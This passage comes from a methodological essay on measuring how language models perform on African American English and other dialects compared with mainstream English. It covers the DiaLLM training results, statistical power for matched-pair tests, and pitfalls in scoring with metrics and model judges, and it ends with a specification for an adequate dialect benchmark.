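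VALUE appeared in 2022 and several dialect benchmarks have followed, yet the gap remains. This is evidence that publishing a dialect benchmark isn't enough to close it. It is weaker evidence against the claim that benchmark scores steer developers, because a benchmark can steer them only if they use it to make decisions. VALUE was two years old when Li and colleagues chose their filter, but it wasn't among their 53 tasks.

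### What dialect training changed in DiaLLM

In July 2026, Painter and colleagues reported on DiaLLM, a project that did train models for dialect. They continued pretraining three small open-weight models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, covering 18 varieties, including those of India, Nigeria and Jamaica. They then instruction-tuned the models on example answers and, in a final alignment stage, adjusted them towards preferred or higher-scoring answers.

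One branch of the project used example answers in ordinary English. The table shows that branch's average scores on GLUE and on VALUE, its African American English counterpart.

| Model | Test | Original model | After continued pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | VALUE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
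| Llama-3.1-8B | VALUE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | VALUE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

The gap between mainstream English and AAE scores shrank for all three models, but only Qwen improved much in AAE, gaining 9.5 points. Llama's AAE score hardly changed, and its gap shrank because it lost 3.6 points in mainstream English. Gemma lost 9.1 points in AAE and 12.0 in mainstream English. A developer who looked only at the gap would count Gemma as a success, even though it got worse for AAE speakers.

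Even Qwen's gain is hard to credit to the dialect text. Its AAE score fell during the continued pretraining and rose only with ordinary instruction tuning. The main results don't include a version of Qwen given the same instruction tuning without the dialect text, so we can't separate the two effects. The dialect text was also from varieties other than AAE. Qwen finished with a higher score on VALUE than on GLUE, so the two averages may not be fully comparable.

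Painter and colleagues also used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the example answers into Australian, Indian or Northern British English, which changed how the models wrote. Two people familiar with each variety compared answers from Llama without knowing which version had produced them. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained version more dialectal than the ordinary one in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. The judges weren't dialect specialists, and their agreement was modest.

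Alignment changed the writing further but barely moved most benchmark scores. One alignment method, GRPO, rewarded the model mainly for using features that a classifier recognised as dialect. For Northern British English, Llama scored 45.7 on VALUE before GRPO and 45.6 after. GRPO produced the highest density of those features of any method, but when the judges had to pick the most dialectal of three methods, GRPO did not get the most votes for any variety.

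This is a small-scale example of a score steering a model, but it steered the model towards what the classifier counted, which wasn't quite what people recognised as their dialect. Users may not want more dialect in the output, either. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in mainstream English. A developer who targeted the amount of dialect in a model's answers could therefore raise the score without pleasing users.

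### Choosing filters with and without dialect items

To test directly whether benchmark scores steer development, a researcher could build models that differ only in which benchmark was used to choose their training-data filter. Nobody appears to have done this. The researcher could start with ten candidate filters and train two small models on the text each filter keeps, using the same amount of text every time. Each model would then answer a set of questions in mainstream English and the same questions in African American English (AAE).

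Next, the researcher would choose a filter under each of three rules, fixed in advance. The first selects the filter with the best mainstream score. The second gives the mainstream and AAE scores equal weight. The third replaces the AAE questions with extra mainstream ones, to check that any change comes from the dialect rather than from a longer test. The researcher would then train a larger model with each chosen filter and measure the dialect gap on new questions by different AAE speakers.

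If all three rules led to the same filter, the benchmark's content made no difference, at least for those candidates. If the AAE rule led to a different filter and the resulting model did better in AAE, that would show that benchmark content can affect how well a model serves dialect speakers. If the filter was different but the model did no better in AAE, that would suggest that filters matter less than the supply of AAE text. To test that, the researcher could repeat the experiment with extra AAE from willing contributors in some of the candidate datasets.

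The computing needed is modest by the standards of this research. Li and colleagues estimate that training a model with 1.4 billion parameters takes 240 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and that training one with 6.9 billion takes 3,700. Training twenty of the smaller models and three of the larger ones would take about 15,900 hours, just over 1% of what the DCLM project used. Small models are a reasonable guide to larger ones on mainstream tests. Across ten ways of selecting data, the scores at those two sizes had a correlation of 0.956. Nobody knows whether this holds for dialect tests. The dialect questions would also have to be easier than MMLU's, on which the small models did little better than guessing.

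Researchers could try the first stage without training new models. Penedo and colleagues released the more than 70 models they trained to compare filters and other processing steps. Running those models on matched questions in mainstream English and AAE would show whether the ranking of the filters changes with the dialect. If it doesn't, adding AAE items to the benchmark would not have changed which filters they chose.

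## Choices that decide whether a test can detect a gap

Many of the gaps found so far are about two or three points, so running FineWeb's models on matched questions would settle little unless the test could detect a gap that small. A test with too few questions can easily miss a gap of that size, and a careless rewrite of the questions can create one.

### Which speakers the test stands for

Test designers rarely specify which population a score labelled "AAE" seems to describe. Ziems and colleagues worked only with speakers in Atlanta. Lin and colleagues collected no personal information from ReDial's writers, to protect their privacy, so we can't tell whether ReDial reflects the AAE of a particular region or generation. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their claims to "system behavior rather than speakers", but a company therefore can't use their results to learn how well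 a system works for its Nigerian customers.

A designer should specify the setting a test represents as well as the speakers, because people use more or less dialect depending on whom they are writing to. One test might represent adults in Georgia who speak AAE at home and use an assistant for work email, while another might represent teenagers asking for help with homework. Recording each writer's region and age in broad bands would let researchers check whether the gap differs between groups while revealing little about any individual.

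### Who writes the items

Although programs are the best way to isolate a single feature, speakers are the best source of natural items, but the instructions they receive affect what they write. ReDial's editing tool opened with the mainstream version in the text box, to make editing easier than asking a chatbot. Writers were also told to leave a passage unchanged if they were unsure about it. Both choices help preserve the correct answer but also encourage writers to keep the original sentence structure. A designer who wants more natural text could ask speakers to read a problem, put it aside and write it as they would send it, then correct any wrong numbers or names.

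The number of writers matters too. ReDial has about 94 items per writer, so one person who tends to be vague could noticeably affect the result. If two speakers each wrote their own version of every item, the designer could check whether the gap depends on the writer.

Ziems and colleagues also tried a small language model trained to rewrite mainstream English in the style of AAE tweets. It produced more varied text than their rules did, but sometimes invented content or dropped key details. A 2026 model would surely make fewer such mistakes, though the shared biases that worry Lin and colleagues could remain.

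### How much dialect to use

Feature density is the number of dialect features in a text divided by the number of places where they could occur. The invented sentence "There is a man who doesn't have a ticket" has four places where an AAE feature could occur. At full density it becomes "It's a man don't have no ticket", with existential "it", a dropped "who", the verb form "don't" and negative concord. At a density of 0.5, it could be "It's a man who don't have a ticket".

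Full density, which Chen and colleagues used, is good for finding weaknesses. If a model loses nothing there, it probably handles the same grammar well in smaller amounts. But we can't tell from a loss at full density how much a typical user loses.

Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, generated text in five regional dialects of Korean. Han sampled a density for each sentence from the range found in real dialect text, because a fixed density makes the sentences too uniform. Han also found that the source text limits how much dialect a program can add. In written prose, the rules produced dialect features at only 39% of their rate in real dialect text. When Han generated colloquial sentences instead, the figure rose to about 80%.

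English exam questions probably have the same limitation, since they contain few conversational phrases. Two tests with the same density setting can therefore contain very different amounts of dialect, so designers should also report the number of dialect features per 100 words.

I would test each item with dialect features at full density and at a typical density. For now, designers would have to estimate the typical density from text messages or social media posts.

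### Whether the correct answer survives the rewrite

Suppose a rewrite accidentally changes the correct answer for 2% of the items, all of which the model would otherwise have got right. If the model reads the rewritten items correctly, the scoring program would mark its answers wrong, adding about 2 points to the measured gap. That is most of the 3.1-point gap that Yang found for GPT-5.5.

Automatic checks like those of Chen and colleagues catch some of these faults. Two of the researchers also labelled 120 rewrites by hand and agreed completely on whether each had kept its meaning. But that sample included no dialect rewrites, only 20 rewrites from each of six style categories, such as indirect and verbose requests.

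In ReDial's final check, GPT-4o judged each pair three times, and a person looked at the pair again only if GPT-4o judged the AAE version invalid all three times. If GPT-4o had a 70% chance of noticing a fault each time, independently of its other judgments, a person would look again at only 34% of the faulty pairs. People had already checked the items before this step.

Similarity scores like Yang's are even less reliable. Multi-VALUE's rewrites scored above 0.98 out of 1, but replacing "before" with "after" in a planning problem could change the answer while leaving almost every word the same.

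The most direct check is to have dialect speakers who didn't write the items solve them without seeing the official answers. If they solve 300 randomly chosen items and find none whose correct answer has changed, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the items have this fault.

### What to compare the dialect version with

Random typing errors, the control that Lin and colleagues tried on ReDial, don't resemble the way people rephrase a question.

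Chen and colleagues included a better comparison, in which a language model rewrote requests to include unusual word order and learner-like mistakes that don't belong to any particular community. The table shows how many points GPT-5.6 Terra lost on these requests and on the four dialects. The dialect figures for ToolTalk and WorkBench are simple averages of the published results.

| Test | Ungrammatical requests | Average of four dialects |
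|---|---|---|
| EnronQA | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| ToolTalk | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| WorkBench | 4.1 | 2.5 |

Chen and colleagues take the EnronQA result as a sign that dialect does more harm than isolated mistakes. But the other two tests suggest the opposite, and the researchers didn't check whether any of these differences could be due to chance.

A comparison with casual mainstream English would be better still, but the ReDial studies lack one. Many AAE speakers also use mainstream English, so the same person could write both versions of each item, keeping care and clarity roughly constant. Suppose a model scored 91% on the original questions, 89.5% on the casual mainstream versions and 88% on the AAE versions. The full gap would be 3 points, but only 1.5 would be specific to AAE.

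### How many pairs are enough

McNemar's test, which Lin et al. and Yang applied to ReDial, depends only on the pairs whose results differ between the two versions. The rates in this example are hypothetical.

| Result | Share of pairs | Out of 300 pairs | Out of 1,125 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 82% | 246 | 923 |
| Right only in mainstream English | 8% | 24 | 90 |
| Right only in dialect | 5% | 15 | 56 |
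| Wrong in both | 5% | 15 | 56 |

The model scores 90% in mainstream English and 87% in dialect, a gap of 3 points. With 300 pairs, the model gets 39 right in only one version, 24 in mainstream English and 15 in dialect. If dialect made no difference, each of those 39 would be equally likely to be right in either version, like a coin toss. A fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 20% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a gap. With 1,125 pairs, the split is 90 to 56, and a fair coin would split at least that unevenly less than 1% of the time.

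Real results will vary around these rates, so a designer also needs to know the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a gap that exists. Let *b* be the share of pairs that the model gets right only in mainstream English, and *c* the share it gets right only in dialect. The number of pairs required is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With *b* = 0.08 and *c* = 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1291 / 0.0009, or about 1,125 pairs. With 300 pairs, the chance of detecting the same gap is only about 30%.

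| Right only in mainstream | Right only in dialect | Gap (points) | Pairs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 3 | 430 |
| 8% | 5% | 3 | 1,125 |
| 20% | 17% | 3 | 3,200 |
| 6.5% | 5.5% | 1 | 9,400 |

The first three rows have the same gap but need very different numbers of pairs. A model that often changes its answer when the wording changes creates a lot of noise, which only more pairs can overcome. A small pilot would give the designer rough values for *b* and *c*.

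Matched pairs are much more efficient than separate sets of questions. A designer who used different questions for each variety would need about 1,770 per variety to detect a gap between 90% and 87% accuracy, and would have to assume that the two sets were equally hard.

At the illustrative 8% and 5% rates, ReDial would have about an 83% chance of detecting a 3-point gap across all 1,216 pairs. But each of its four tasks has only about 240 to 360 pairs, so it isn't surprising that the gap sometimes disappears or reverses on a single task. EnronQA has just 400 questions, yet Chen and colleagues found significant losses of less than 3 points in three of the four dialects. Such small losses could be significant only because few results differed between the two versions of the questions. For a loss of 2.7 points, the limit is about 25 questions.

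These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true of ReDial. Its 162 FOLIO items consist of 81 problems and an edited version of each. A model that misreads a problem may well misread its edited version too, so those items provide less evidence than 162 unrelated ones.

The casual mainstream control also requires a larger test. If the model's results differ on 13% of the pairs, as in the main example, detecting a 1.5-point difference between the casual mainstream and AAE versions would take about 4,500 items.

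### Points, percentages and errors

GPT-5.5's drop in accuracy from 91.1% to 88.0% on the repaired ReDial items can sound minor or alarming, depending on how a researcher describes it. Accuracy falls by 3.1 points, or about 3.4% in relative terms, but the error rate rises from 8.9% to 12.0%, which is about 35% more errors.

The choice of measure can even change which model looks worst.

| Model, reasoning step by step | Mainstream (%) | AAE (%) | Gap (points) | Relative fall in accuracy | Increase in errors |
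|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 3% | 35% |
| Qwen 3, larger model | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 5% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 10% | 13% |

Llama 3 8B has the largest gap in points but the smallest relative increase in errors, because it already makes many errors in mainstream English. The gap in points is the best main figure because it measures how many more questions out of 100 the model gets wrong for a dialect speaker. The relative increase is also useful for an accurate model, because users may stop checking its answers.

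Percentage increases are unreliable when there are few errors. On the planning problems, GPT-5.5 Mini made 5 errors in mainstream English and 8 in AAE, a 60% increase that comes from only three questions.

### Questions that are too easy

If a model can answer a question after understanding only half of it, the test won't detect that it misread the rest. This is a ceiling effect, in which the items are too easy to separate good performance from slightly worse. A test with a high mainstream score has this problem only if the dialect version is also too easy. In Yang's study, missing one condition in a planning problem can change the answer, and the larger Qwen model's score on these problems fell from 98.7% in the mainstream version to 92.4% in the dialect version.

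Chen and colleagues varied the difficulty of their EnronQA questions. Of the questions they had previously answered correctly, models failed the dialect versions of 5.4% of those that asked for two or more things, but only 2.9% of those that referred to an earlier message. These figures overstate the net effect because they leave out questions that models answered correctly only in dialect, but they suggest that some kinds of question are more sensitive to dialect than others.

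Designers should set the difficulty of the questions using models that they don't plan to test. If they kept only the questions that a tested model answers correctly in mainstream English, the test would count answers that become wrong in the dialect but miss any that become right.

### Repeated runs and many comparisons

A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Researchers often try to prevent this by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. But Han found that results still varied and reported the median of three runs. Chen and colleagues ran each agent task three times and averaged the results for each item before testing for significance. Yang lacked the resources to repeat every experiment.

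Three runs of 300 pairs are not the same as 900 pairs. If *n* is the number of pairs and *k* the number of runs, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

(variation between items + variation between runs / *k*) / *n*

More runs reduce only the variation between runs, so counting each run as new evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is. Running the mainstream questions twice also helps, because it shows how often the model changes its answer when the wording stays the same.

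Testing many models or dialects makes false alarms more likely. When no gap exists, about one comparison in 20 will still be significant at the 5% level. Chen and colleagues published uncorrected p-values for GPT-5.6 Terra on four dialects and three tests. Seven of the 12 results were significant. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so most of the seven are probably real, but we can't tell which ones might be false alarms.

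The Holm-Bonferroni correction guards against this. With 16 tests, as in Yang's re-run, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/16, or about 0.003. The next smallest must be below 0.05/15, and so on until one fails. A designer should allow for this correction when choosing the number of pairs. At the strictest threshold, detecting the 3-point gap in the main example would require about 2,070 pairs instead of 1,125.

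### One result for each variety

An average across varieties may not match the result for any of them. GPT-5.6 Terra lost an average of 7.6 points on ToolTalk, but its losses ranged from zero in Black South African English to 14.7 points in Indian English. A developer who saw only the average wouldn't know that the system might be failing speakers of Indian English much more often than others.

But ToolTalk is so small that much of this range could be chance. A test needs enough pairs for each variety, not just enough in total. If the budget allows only 1,200 pairs, testing one dialect with all of them is more informative than testing four with 300 each.

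A designer who reports an average should say how it weights the varieties. Weighting them equally and weighting them by number of users are both reasonable, but the two averages measure different things.

### Scoring open-ended answers

Scoring is simple when the answer is a number, a choice from a list or code that a program can run. For summaries and longer explanations, researchers often use looser metrics than DROP's exact matching, such as counting the words an answer shares with a reference. These metrics can still penalise a correct answer written in dialect.

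Suppose the reference answer is "She doesn't have a ticket". The AAE answer "She don't have no ticket" means the same thing but shares only three of the five words. The wrong answer "She does have a ticket" shares four. A metric that counts shared words would therefore score the wrong answer higher.

*Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* (Sun, Sellam and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general test. A metric is dialect-robust if it treats two dialect versions of a sentence as more alike than two sentences with different meanings. According to the paper's abstract, leading metrics at the time failed this test, and dialect features often lowered a score more than a change in meaning did. The researchers then developed NANO, a training method that gives a metric information about languages and regions. It made metrics more robust without weakening their agreement with human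 ratings.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) adapted this test for translation. It took pairs of different translations that people had rated as perfect and changed the meaning of one in each pair by adding, deleting or replacing a word or phrase. A designer could do the same with answers in AAE before trusting a metric to score them.

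Developers now often use another language model as the judge. A model judge doesn't depend on shared words, but it may handle dialect poorly. Mire and colleagues found that reward models, which do a similar job during training, were less accurate on rule-written AAE. This is a good reason to check model judges too.

The judge can exaggerate the gap by marking down a model's AAE reply for its grammar. It can also make the gap look too small if it misreads an AAE question in the same way as the model, because it may then accept a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 both to approve the rewritten requests and to grade the EnronQA answers. One of the models they tested was GPT-5.4 mini, which is closely related to the judge and could easily make the same mistakes.

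*DialectGen* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate images and video, solves part of this problem well by giving the model a dialect prompt but comparing the resulting image with the mainstream version of the prompt. The scorer never has to read the dialect. A text benchmark could likewise show the judge the mainstream question in both conditions.

That wouldn't stop the judge from penalising answers written in dialect. To check, a designer could give the judge correct and incorrect answers in both varieties and see whether the scores depend on the dialect. People who speak the dialect should also grade a random sample.

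A test that scores how much dialect a model writes can mislead if the model's training text was generated using the same words the test counts. Han trained a model on dialect text made by rules and scored its output by counting regional words. The rules could produce every word on the scorer's list. By this measure, the artificial text gave 91.8% of the improvement that real dialect text did. Han then removed a fifth of the regional words from the rules and scored the new model only on the removed words. The figure fell to 8.1%, while three measures that didn't use the word list hardly changed. The original score had mostly measured whether the model had learned the list.

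The DiaLLM project could have a similar problem. Painter and colleagues rewrote training answers with Multi-VALUE, whose rules come from the eWAVE atlas, and one of their two prompts for a model judge listed the atlas's features. The other prompt didn't list them, which makes it a useful check.

### How well people do

Pan and colleagues point out that people might also do worse on dialect questions. For example, a reader who doesn't know the dialect may take a double negative literally. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Yang reports people's scores on ReDial, so we don't know how much of the models' gap would also appear in human scores.

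The most useful human baseline comes from people who speak both AAE and mainstream English. If they do equally well on both versions of the test, the rewriting probably hasn't made the problems harder. If they score 1 point lower in AAE, about 1 point of the model's gap may come from the items.

Comparing a model with readers who don't know AAE could help a company decide whether replacing its support staff with the model would make the service worse for AAE speakers. But these readers' scores shouldn't set the standard for a fair model. If a model misreads AAE as often as they do, it still gives AAE speakers worse answers than it gives other users.

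No participant should answer both versions of the same problem, because they would remember it. One group could answer the odd-numbered items in AAE and the even-numbered ones in mainstream English, while another group does the reverse. Writing code would take too long, so for programming problems participants could choose which of several short programs solves the problem.

A human baseline also needs to be large. If people's results varied as much as those in the McNemar example, 300 pairs would give a margin of error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to reveal badly damaged items, but not to subtract a human gap from a 3-point model gap.

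### Specification for an adequate test

- **Speakers:** The documentation names the speakers and the setting that the test represents.
- **Writing:** At least two of those speakers write each item in dialect, and the same people also write it in casual mainstream English.
- **Density:** The test includes a typical level of dialect and, separately, a worst case. The designer reports both.
- **Answers:** Other dialect speakers solve a random sample of at least 300 items. The designer corrects any faults and repeats the check until a fresh sample has none.
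- **Size:** The designer decides the smallest gap that matters and runs a pilot to estimate *b* and *c*. At the illustrative rates, a 3-point gap requires about 1,125 pairs per variety. Separating dialect from casual wording, or testing many models, requires more.
- **Running:** Each model answers every version at least three times with the same settings, and the researcher averages the runs for each item.
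- **Scoring:** Items have answers that a program can check wherever possible. Otherwise, the judge sees the mainstream question, and dialect speakers grade a sample of the answers.
- **Reporting:** For each variety, the results include both scores, the gap in points with its margin of error, the number of errors, the values of *b* and *c*, and the scores of people who speak both varieties.
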